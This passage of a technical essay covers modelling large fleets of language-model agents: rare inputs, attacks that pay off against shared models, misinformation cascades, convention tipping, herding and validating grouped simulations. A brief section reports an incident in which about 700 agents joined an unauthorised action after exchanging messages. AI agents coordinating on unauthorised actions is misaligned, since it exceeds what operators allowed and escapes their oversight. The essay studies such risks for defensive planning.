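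Running the same 1,000 inputs again would give more accurate probabilities for those inputs but would not measure the missing kind. The test would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including even one of that kind. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can succeed. A wider margin of error helps only if the modeller bases it on past forecasts that also missed something similar. Replaying old traffic can catch kinds of input that have already occurred, but not those that arrive with a new tool or a new form of attack.

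Attackers look for such inputs, and they have more reason to when many instances run the same model. Nagaraj and Lee show that when an attacker's gain grows with the size of the fleet but the cost of the attack does not, the risk from a shared model also grows with the fleet. Suppose finding a message that tricks the model costs $50,000, and the attacker gains $10 from each instance. The attacker would lose $40,000 against 1,000 instances but make almost $10 million against a million. A trial with 1,000 instances could therefore run for years without encountering such an attack. Mixing several models would help only if a message that tricks one of them does not also work on the others.

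## When do a few unusual agents change what the whole population does?

A forecast can correctly predict how often agents commit a rare act and still leave out how the other agents react to it. Suppose one refund agent wrongly posts on a shared channel that refunds have stopped. If the others mostly ignore the message, the population damps the mistake, and the operator has to correct only one agent. If enough of them repeat it, the population amplifies the mistake, and refunds may stop everywhere.

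Whether a few misinformed agents can change the whole population depends on R, the average number of other agents that each misinformed agent misinforms. If R is below 1, a single mistake leads to 1/(1 − R) misinformed agents on average, counting the first. That is two agents for R = 0.5 and ten for R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the mistake can keep spreading until there are no agents left to misinform.

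### One start, or a thousand at once

Let R be 2, and let the number of agents that each one misinforms follow a Poisson distribution, which suits a message that many agents see and few believe. The first agent then has a chance of e^(−2), or 13.5%, of misinforming nobody. A chain can also die out later. Write q for the probability that a chain started by one agent eventually dies out. If the first agent misinforms k others, all k of their chains have to die out too, which has probability q^k. Averaging over k gives

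q = e^(−2(1 − q))

and the solution is q ≈ 0.203. About one chain in five dies out by chance.

A deterministic model of the average agent always predicts that misinformation will spread. One misinformed agent becomes 2, then 4, and 1,024 after ten rounds. In a very large fleet, the true average after ten rounds is also 1,024, but 20% of chains have died out by then and the surviving chains average nearly 1,300 agents. The deterministic model can also spread a fraction of an agent. If a false message appears once in 100 days on average, the model adds a hundredth of a misinformed agent on the first day and starts doubling it.

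Using super-individuals causes the opposite timing error. In a fleet of a million agents that produces one such message every 100 days, a chain takes off about once in 125 days. With super-individuals of weight 1,000, a message appears only once in 100,000 days, so outbreaks are about 800 times too rare. But 1,000 agents then start spreading the message together, and the probability that all their chains die out is 0.203^1,000, so an outbreak is practically certain once a message appears. This assumes that the members of a block pass the message on separately. If they also misinform others in blocks, the chance of dying out returns to about 20%, but the smallest incident involves 1,000 agents.

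A few unusual agents can change these odds without changing the average. Suppose one agent in ten is a coordinator that misinforms 20 others on average, and the rest misinform nobody. R is still 2, but now 92% of chains die out, because most start with an agent that misinforms nobody. The other 8% grow quickly. An operator could stop every chain by checking only what coordinators pass on, but could not discover this from a model with ten identical agents.

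### Group size and conventions

R was a fixed number in this example, but a language model's reaction depends on what it has already read. Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured such reactions in a naming game (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, 2025). Agents are paired at random, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five encounters but is given no information about the rest of the population.

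An agent's memory in this game has only 1,365 possible states. The researchers built a lookup table of the language model's probability of choosing each word in each state, then had simulated agents choose words at random according to those probabilities. Their choices could therefore vary by chance, unlike those in the billion-agent simulation, whose table stored one outcome per entry. The results closely matched those of live language models.

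The population's choice could differ from what its members preferred at the start. Copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 with empty memories preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". When copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew. The population size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

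In a small group, a few early choices can fill most agents' memories before the other word has had a chance to spread. In a large group, each choice reaches only a tiny share of the agents, and the random differences largely cancel. Flint and colleagues describe the large-population limit with a mean-field equation. If x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + sum over i and j of x_i · x_j · P_k(i, j)

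where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j.

Above the threshold size, simulations matched the equation's predictions. The equation also accounted for two pairs of words on which large Llama populations never agreed. This is good evidence that a modeller can sometimes predict a large population's behaviour without simulating each member. But the equation tracks the share of agents in each of 1,365 memory states, so it retains far more information than a single average agent would.

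The result also depends on the design of the game. Any agent can meet any other, and all of them run on the same model with the same rules. They start with empty memories and remember only a few encounters. For many pairs of words, agreement on either word is stable once reached, so the same equation can predict different winners from different starting points. A separate calculation is needed for a population that already has a convention, or one in which some agents never adapt.

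### When agreement is a lottery

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, derived how large a population must be before a weak preference outweighs chance. In this model, each agent holds a probability for every label. A speaker draws one label from its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label. If there are two labels, the population starts evenly divided and speakers lean towards one label by a small amount h, that label wins with a probability of about

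1 / (1 + e^(−N·h/α))

where N is the number of agents.

With α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, an undecided agent picks the favoured label 50.25% of the time. A tester would need about 150,000 replies to distinguish this from an even split. Yet the favoured label wins in about 60% of populations of 8, 98% of populations of 80 and practically all populations of 800. Tests on single instances could easily miss a preference that determines what the whole population does.

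In one experiment, GPT-4o agents named something "Dog" or "Cat". The winning name varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. A modeller who replaced the 800 agents with eight super-individuals, each speaking and listening as a unit, would in effect be simulating only 8 agents, so a predictable outcome would look random.

Populations can also reach agreement when no agent prefers any label. One agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next agent, and Tanaka calls the result memetic drift, by analogy with genes that spread by luck. The measure of agreement, U, is the sum of the squared average probabilities of the labels. With K labels it rises from 1/K, when the population is evenly divided, to 1, when everyone agrees. If all agents stay similar to one another, U after t interactions is approximately

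U(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/K) · e^(−α²t/N²)

Twice as many agents therefore need four times as many interactions to reach the same level of agreement, or twice as many per agent.

Tanaka tested this with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, using three made-up labels and populations of 2 to 32 agents. The early rise in agreement and the time to consensus both scaled roughly as predicted, and one fitted α per model was enough for all population sizes. But each size had only five runs, and the timings include only runs that ended in agreement, so they may leave out the slowest runs.

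Tanaka reports that the mean-field curve runs too slowly when α is close to 1, because real listeners then switch completely after a single message instead of moving gradually. When α is small, the curve reportedly runs slightly too fast. The proposed explanation is that agents who have made up their minds send messages that are less random than the average agent's, which is another case of the curvature bias.

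This second explanation is hard to square with the paper's exact formula, which gives the expected rise in U per interaction as

(α²/N²) · [ 1 − U + ( 2/(N − 1) − 1/N ) · V ]

where V measures how much the agents disagree. The mean-field curve leaves out the last term, which is never negative, so simulated populations should on average keep up with the curve or beat it. Once some disagreement has built up among 24 agents, the formula implies that agreement grows about 11% faster than the curve for α = 0.2 and about twice as fast for α = 1. The reported lag at small α may just be chance. A modeller who needs the time of an event, and not only its eventual outcome, should therefore check the curve against individual-level runs.

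### How many committed agents overturn a convention?

Chance matters less in large populations, but a minority that never changes its choice can still have a large effect. The critical mass is the smallest share of such committed agents that can overturn an established convention. In theoretical models, it is usually between 10% and 40%, and in an experiment with people it was 25%.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found no single threshold at which committed agents overturn a convention among language models. They started populations in full agreement on one word and added committed agents, which always answered with another. They used four openly available models, and their word pairs included the 28 that can be formed from eight names for emotions. For one pair, 3% committed agents were enough to overturn the convention in a DeepSeek population, but reversing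 the change took more than 63%. Another pair needed 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. In one case, a DeepSeek population switched words without any committed agents, and no number of them could switch it back.

In small populations, the critical mass of committed agents varied from run to run and could rise or fall as the population grew. In large populations it was stable, and a mean-field model reproduced it. The model puts committed agents in a separate state that no agent enters or leaves. Averaging their behaviour over the whole population would not work, because an agent that uses the new word 3% of the time still adapts to the majority, while a committed agent keeps using the new word regardless.

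Representative instances can easily get the size of the minority wrong. In a population of 1,000 with a critical mass of 3%, 30 committed agents are enough to change a convention. Ten super-individuals, each standing for 100 agents, can't represent a group of 30. The simulation has to either leave the minority out or more than triple it to 100, which could overturn conventions that 30 agents could not.

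The risk also depends on whether the agents become committed independently. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of getting stuck on the new word and, as a simplification, that the critical mass is 3% at every population size. A population of 100 then reaches the critical mass by chance about 8% of the time, and a population of 1,000 does so less than once in a million times. But if one faulty update makes 3% of the agents get stuck, a larger population is no safer.

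The list of available words can change the critical mass too. Flint and colleagues found that adding a suitable third word, which no committed agent promoted, often lowered the critical mass for the changes that were otherwise hardest. Moving the population to an intermediate convention first could also reduce the total share of committed agents needed, but fewer than one in ten of these two-step routes did so. A surrogate that offers only the old and new words would miss both effects.

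All of these words earned the same points, so the agents had little reason to prefer one except to match their partners. Refund agents have instructions and customer records to go by, which would normally make a mistaken convention harder to establish. The 3% figure shows that a small minority can be enough, but it isn't an estimate for a business process.

### Herding in parallel worlds

In the naming game, agents remember only their most recent encounters. Many real systems instead keep a running count, such as the number of downloads or recommendations. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such counts in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by running the same population several times in separate "worlds".

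Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The experiment ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models, using 168,480 agents in total. For each model, one world had 1,440 agents who chose without seeing any recommendation counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order. Another eight worlds of the same size also showed the counts, but listed the most recommended songs first.

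Two random halves of a population recommended almost the same songs without counts, but with counts the worlds' recommendations diverged, even though the model, the songs and the way of assigning personalities were the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions match, measured how far each world's recommendations moved from those made without counts. On average, it was about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with people when titles were in random order, and four times as large when popular songs came first.

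The first agents were unusual only because they came first. For all 13 models, when popular songs headed the list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted those of the remaining 690 better than the songs' appeal measured without counts did. The same was true for 12 of the models when titles were in random order. In the experiment with people, later participants moved the rankings back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, but the language-model populations showed no consistent correction.

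The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to the songs and could try as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. Models with higher scores on a general capability index strayed less, so newer models may herd less than most of those tested. But among the tested models, lower susceptibility did not guarantee that a population corrected itself.

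A larger population does not always make the result more predictable. In a simple example, two songs start with one recommendation each, and each new agent recommends a song with a probability equal to that song's current share of recommendations. On average, each song ends with half the recommendations, but this average describes few individual runs because early choices have a lasting effect. After a million agents, the first song's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so it lies between 45% and 55% in only one run in ten.

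Grouping agents makes such a population even more extreme. If the first simulated agent has a weight of 100, its song then has 101 of the 102 recommendations, and the next agent almost always chooses the same song. When agents are simulated individually, the first 100 all choose the same song only about 2% of the time.

A modeller who simulates 720 agents individually, but only once, gets many observations of how an agent responds to counts and only one observation of which song wins. To estimate how often a particular song wins, the modeller needs to run the simulation many separate times.

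### Which agents caused the extreme event?

After an extreme event, a modeller can rerun the simulation with some actions changed to see which ones mattered. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this for severe uncertainty about inflation in a simulated economy of 10 agents, volatile share prices in a simulated stock market of 10, and strong polarisation in a simulated social network of 20.

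The method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. The program replaces the agents' actions with alternatives that experts consider safe, then restores the original actions one at a time in random order and measures how much risk each one adds. A panicked sale may do little harm alone but a lot after another one, so each action's score is the average risk it adds over about 1,000 random orders. An agent's contribution is the sum of its actions' scores.

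In the stock market, replacing the ten highest-scoring actions, out of about 270, reduced the risk by 51% to 78%, depending on the language model. Replacing ten random actions changed it by less than 9%. Replacing the top ten reduced the risk by 9% to 40% in the social network and 1% to 57% in the economy, so a few actions did not always explain the event. This test uses the same safe replacements as the scoring, so it can't show whether a more careful agent would have chosen them.

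Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents usually drives extreme events. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 if a single agent contributes everything. The averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.61. The coefficient would be 0.45 if three agents out of ten equally shared three quarters of the total contribution and the other seven equally shared the rest, so contributions can be this uneven without one agent dominating. The researchers analysed only runs with an extreme event, five for each setting, so their results don't show whether contributions are more even in ordinary runs.

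A modeller who picked one of those ten agents at random as the representative would miss the influential three 70% of the time. The scores can't guide that choice, because the program can compute them only after a complete individual-level run in which the event happened. But they can suggest which traits to keep separate next time. In one stock-market example, the agent that contributed most had instructions to invest for the short term, and the one that contributed least, for the long term.

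In the economy, most of the risk had built up between a fifth and halfway through the run, so rare-event splitting could track the build-up. In the social network, the risk appeared very shortly before the event.

### Conditions that favour amplification

These experiments gave agents narrow choices in artificial settings, but interaction also matters in less restricted ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026 involving agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined an unauthorised action. A single instance running alone would have had no other agents to exchange messages with. Independent copies could have matched the number taking part, but they could not have shown how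 the agents' messages influenced each other.

Audience size is the condition that changes most between a trial and a full deployment. Suppose that the whole fleet reads one channel, and each agent that reads a false message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating it. With 100 agents, R (the average number of agents that repeat the message each time it is posted) is about 0.1, and the message nearly always stops with the first agent. With 10,000 agents, R is about 10 and the message almost always spreads, even though each agent's chance of repeating it is the same. Separate channels for teams of 100 would bring R back to about 0.1, provided that few agents carry messages between teams.

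Amplification is also more likely if the record of an act lasts. An agent with a short memory soon replaces one odd message with ordinary ones, but a shared count or file can keep influencing agents long after the agent that wrote to it has stopped. The influence is strongest when agents have little other basis for choosing, as with two equally rewarded words or a list of unfamiliar songs. Agents that can check a claim against their own records have a reason to disagree with the majority, but only if they use those records and don't treat other agents' agreement as proof.

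A persistent agent is usually more dangerous than one that makes a single mistake, because it keeps acting after the others have answered it. Its position also matters, since a coordinator can reach every team, while an agent with the same fault that only one colleague reads may change nothing. Before assigning weights, a modeller should look for agents whose behaviour persists and whose messages spread widely, and simulate them individually. Simulating only those agents would miss a chain that begins with an ordinary agent's chance mistake, so if R could be above 1, the ordinary agents that read and repeat messages also need separate draws.

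## How should a grouped simulation be tested against an individual one?

After deciding which agents to simulate separately, a modeller still has to find out how grouping the rest affects the results. The direct way is to run a grouped model and an individual-level model side by side. Most mistakes in this comparison come from choices the modeller makes before running either model.

### Choosing what to compare

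The test should start from a decision. Suppose the operator of the million agents wants to know whether a team that can repair 50 deletions a day is large enough, and would hire more people if the team were overloaded on more than 1% of days. The quantity to compare is then the share of days with more than 50 deletions. Mistaking 2% for 0.5% would lead to the wrong decision, while mistaking 0.01% for 0.02% would be harmless. The average number of deletions would be a poor choice because it stays correct at any weight.

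Naming the observables in advance also prevents the modeller from choosing the ones that happen to agree. *Parallelization Strategies for Spatial Agent-Based Models* (2015) compared versions of a simulation on 36 measures, six for each of six outputs. If 36 measures were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, two identical models would appear to differ on at least one measure 84% of the time. A modeller who tests that many measures needs either a stricter threshold for each or a short list of the ones that matter.

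Some observables are useless for testing because almost any model would reproduce them. Itkin screens for these by replacing the agents with a policy that contains no behaviour. The published results for EconAgent, the simulated economy, include a correlation of −0.918 between unemployment and output, which looks like Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. When Itkin had every household decide whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation was −0.998. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working, so the correlation is close to an accounting identity.

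EconAgent's Phillips curve, the link between unemployment and wage inflation, passes the screen. It appeared only when households worked more as prices rose. The fitted surrogate gave a correlation of −0.57, close to the published −0.62. But the correlation strengthened with population size, from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, so a match is weak evidence unless the populations are the same size. Using 20 representatives for 500 households could weaken the correlation even if each representative behaved correctly.

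The refund firm could run the same screen. If it replaces its agents with coin tosses and busy days still have more refunds, the correlation between requests and refunds can't be used to test the agents. The firm could also try a crude grouping, such as one agent for the whole fleet. If an observable comes out right even then, it can't be used to judge whether a finer grouping is good enough.

### Running the two models

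The modeller should first run the grouped program with a weight of 1, where its results should match the individual-level model's. If they don't, the programs differ in something other than grouping, and the modeller should find the difference before going further.

The next step uses the largest individual-level model that the modeller can afford to run repeatedly. In Zheng and colleagues' full reference runs, each agent answered eight multiple-choice questions. A run with 10,000 agents took an hour and a half and cost $6.12, and one with 100,000 took 14.7 hours and cost $60.14, almost as much as ten of the smaller runs. If 5% of runs go badly wrong, estimating that share to within about one percentage point takes roughly 475 runs, or $2,900 at the smaller size. Agents that use tools over many steps would cost far more.

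The grouped and individual simulations need the same starting population, network, prompts, language model and incoming requests. Small differences can change the results. When Itkin asked the language model to reason before deciding, the Phillips correlation in the surrogate economy moved from −0.43 to −0.73. After the start, each simulation has to keep its own history. Zheng and colleagues did this, so nothing from their grouped simulation entered the full reference run.

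The modeller should then repeat the comparison with other starting populations. Zheng and colleagues used a single random seed for nearly everything. For ten million agents, they report a 95% interval of 0.0938 to 0.0942 for the divergence, but this covers only variation among the agents within one pair of runs and, as they acknowledge, not variation between runs. A different network could easily give a result outside that interval.

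A modeller can check whether the results settle by lowering the weight in steps. Halving it repeatedly from 64 to 2 takes six grouped runs, which together make fewer calls than one individual-level run. But results can seem to settle too early. In the deletion example, the share of days without a deletion barely changes between a weight of 10,000 (99.9%) and one of 1,000 (99%), although both figures are far from the true share. A plateau is only informative once the weight is low enough for several super-individuals to act in a typical period.

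At each weight, the modeller compares whole distributions across runs:

- **Peaks.** Record the height and date of the peak in each run. If one run peaks at 100 incidents on day 10 and another at 100 on day 20, their average curve may never rise much above 50.
- **Time to the first event.** Keep the runs in which nothing happened and compare the share of runs with an event by each date. Dropping them makes the event seem to come sooner than it does.
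- **Location.** Count which channels, accounts or files the agents touched, because totals can hide errors there, as they did when Parry and Evans matched the aphids' density over time but not their positions.
- **Rare acts.** Count each kind separately, and record how many happened at once.

### Three levels of agreement

Two models that both involve chance will never produce exactly the same results, so the modeller has to decide what counts as agreement. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) addressed this in *Aligning Simulation Models* by trying to make one simulation reproduce another, which they called docking. The target was Axelrod's small model of how culture spreads. Agents on a square grid have several cultural traits and copy traits from their neighbours, more readily from those who already resemble them. When no further change is possible, the program counts the regions within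 which all agents have the same culture. The other simulation, Sugarscape, was a much larger program whose agents could also move, trade and fight, and the researchers switched off most of these extra behaviours.

They distinguished three levels of agreement:

- numerical identity, in which both models give the same numbers;
- distributional equivalence, in which statistical tests can't tell their distributions of results apart;
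- relational equivalence, in which the results have the same relationships, such as a quantity that falls as the population grows.

An operator who wants to know which of two safeguards works better may need only relational equivalence. An operator deciding how large a response team should be needs the distributions to agree, at least in the part that determines how often the team is overloaded. Numerical identity is a sensible standard for the check at a weight of 1, if both programs can use the same random numbers in the same order.

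Axtell and colleagues could not distinguish Axelrod's model from Sugarscape in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the largest grid they compared, with 400 agents, where Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. The models still agreed relationally, since both had fewer regions on this grid than on one with 100 agents.

They traced the gap to the order in which agents took turns, a difference they had noticed at the start but thought too small to fix. Sugarscape gave every agent one turn before any agent had a second, while Axelrod's model picked an agent at random each time, so some had several turns before others had any. Once Sugarscape used the random order, the two models agreed on all 12 comparisons.

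Grouping also changes the order of events. If 1,000 agents post to a shared channel one after another, the last can read 999 earlier posts, but if ten super-individuals post in their place, the last can read only nine. A modeller who finds a gap between the two simulations should therefore try changing the order before attributing the gap to the weight.

### Why finding no difference is weak evidence

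The usual statistical test starts from the hypothesis that the two models are the same and rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it. Axtell and colleagues point out that this makes the test easier to pass with a small sample, because differences are harder to detect with fewer runs. On the 400-agent grid, they found that the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.5, which counted as a difference because the threshold for forty runs of each model was 0.304. With ten runs of each, the threshold would have been about 0.6, and the same gap would have passed.

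The problem is worse for rare events. Suppose an incident happens in 3 of 30 individual-level runs and in none of 30 grouped runs. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.24, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. Yet the grouped model may be unable to produce the incident at all. The difference would be significant only if the incident happened in at least six of the individual-level runs.

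Axtell and colleagues suggest reversing the burden of proof. The modeller chooses the largest acceptable difference and claims agreement only if the data rule out anything larger. They note that such a test would rarely have a simple formula, so they propose bootstrap methods, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the runs.

For a simple average, a rough calculation is enough to show how many days to simulate. With the million agents, daily deletions have a standard deviation of 3.2 in the individual-level model and 10 in the grouped model with a weight of 10. Suppose the operator will accept an error of one deletion a day in the average. After 30 simulated days of each model, the 90% interval extends about three deletions either side of the measured difference, so the operator couldn't claim agreement even if the two measured averages were identical. Narrowing the interval to one deletion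 either side takes about 300 days of each model. Under this rule, running too few days makes it harder to claim agreement.

A test can also find differences that aren't there. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published market simulation. Before comparing their program with the original, the researchers compared it with itself. Their first measure of agreement could wrongly find a difference between two sets of results from the same code between a quarter and almost half of the time, so they looked for a better one.

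Anyone testing a grouped model can do the same by repeatedly splitting the individual-level runs into two random halves and comparing them. The distances between halves show how much difference chance produces. A distance between the grouped and individual-level models means little without this baseline, calculated for samples of the same size.

### A good score that misses a thousand agents

Zheng and colleagues, like many others, summarise agreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

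½ · sum of P·log₂(P/M) + ½ · sum of Q·log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over all possible behaviours. Suppose 1 agent in 10,000 in the individual-level model shows some dangerous behaviour, and the grouped model replaces it with the ordinary one. The rare behaviour has a share p = 0.0001 in P, 0 in Q and p/2 in M. Its contribution is

½ · p · log₂( p / (p/2) ) = p/2 = 0.00005

and the terms for the ordinary behaviour almost exactly cancel. The divergence is therefore about 0.00005 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a population of ten million, the grouped model has lost 1,000 agents.

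The lowest divergence Zheng and colleagues report in any of their tests is 0.002, at least 40 times the divergence from losing the dangerous behaviour. A harmless error can also raise the divergence more than that loss does. If the individual-level model splits evenly between two common answers and the grouped model splits 51 to 49, the divergence is 0.00007 bits. A modeller using this score to choose between a grouped model with that error and one that lost the dangerous behaviour would choose the latter.

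Measuring the score more precisely wouldn't help much in a small test. If 10,000 agents independently choose among five common answers, two runs of the same model will typically differ by about 0.00014 bits by chance. The share of agents that give the same answer in both models isn't a better warning, since losing the behaviour lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points.

The test should report how many agents show the behaviour, because a result such as "expected 1,000, found none" is hard to overlook. The individual-level run must also be large enough to include the behaviour. If one agent in 10,000 shows it, a random sample of 10,000 agents has a 37% chance of including none of them, and the two models would then agree perfectly because both counts are zero.

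### When the full population is too large to run

Nobody will run the individual-level model even once for ten million agents with tools and memory. The modeller can instead test smaller populations, audit random agents in the full-size grouped simulation, or compare the simulation with deployment records.

Small populations allow a complete comparison, including how the agents influence one another, but the agreement may not hold at full size. For example, Axelrod's model and the first version of Sugarscape were indistinguishable with 25 agents and with 100, and differed only with 400.

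Extrapolating the error from smaller populations is also risky. The error of Itkin's consumption surrogate was still shrinking at the largest population tested, which was well below the size where the error levels off. Extending that trend to ten million households would give an error less than a twentieth of what Itkin's formula implies.

A small test can't reproduce the full-size grouping either. Suppose 10,000 super-individuals, each with a weight of 1,000, represent ten million agents. A test with 10,000 agents could keep the same weight, but that leaves only ten super-individuals, which makes the test too harsh. If it kept 10,000 super-individuals instead, each would have a weight of 1, so there would be no grouping to test. Zheng and colleagues checked their method with six other language models and three other scenarios, but always with 10,000 agents and prototypes for a fifth of them.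 With ten million agents, the method queried 0.26% of them per round, equivalent to 26 out of 10,000. A better plan is to fix the weight, test several increasing population sizes, and treat any change in the error as a warning.

Random audits can be used on a full-size simulation but, like the shadow audits, can't reveal when the grouped simulation has put an agent in the wrong situation. They are also imprecise for rare acts. With 5,200 audits a round for eight rounds, an act by 1 agent in 10,000 would appear about four times, so an estimate of 1,000 such agents would typically be off by about half.

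Deployment records are the only check that includes real requests and real consequences. But as with the New York forecasts, a gap between the simulation and the records combines aggregation error with error from unrealistic simulated behaviour. *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015) cautions that statistical tests may not be the best way to compare a model with the system it represents. With enough records, even a very useful simulation would fail a test of exact agreement, so the operator should look at the size of the difference.

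The records also show only one of the ways events could have gone. If a shared trigger overloads the response team once in 400 days on average, a year of records has a 40% chance of containing no such overload. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing as well. If monitoring catches half of all wrong payments, a perfect simulation will predict twice as many as the records show. And the records can't test predictions about a fleet ten times larger than any the operator has run.

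The choice of test depends mainly on whether the agents interact. If each agent handles its own requests and never reads what the others write, grouping can't put it in the wrong situation, and random audits are the best use of the budget. If agents read one another's messages, the operator needs individual-level runs at several sizes, even if the largest is far smaller than the real fleet. If the fleet is growing in stages, the operator can also write down a forecast before each expansion and compare it with the records afterwards. This would test the extrapolation to larger fleets, although changes in customers or software between stages could also affect the result.

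### What to report

Axtell and colleagues needed the results of all 210 original runs for their comparison, because averages alone can't show whether two distributions match. A report on a grouped simulation should therefore include enough for someone else to repeat the test:

- the decision, the observables and the largest acceptable error in each, with the date the modeller fixed them;
- the number of real agents, simulated agents and agents queried per step;
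- the grouping traits, the weights and the rule for copying or combining behaviour;
- the language model, prompts, sampling settings and order in which agents act;
- the number of runs and of different starting populations, with the result of every run;
- the results at every weight tried, and the difference between the individual-level model and itself;
- the expected and observed count of each rare act or, where there were none, the upper limit from the 3/n rule;
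- the largest population simulated individually, and which conclusions go beyond it.
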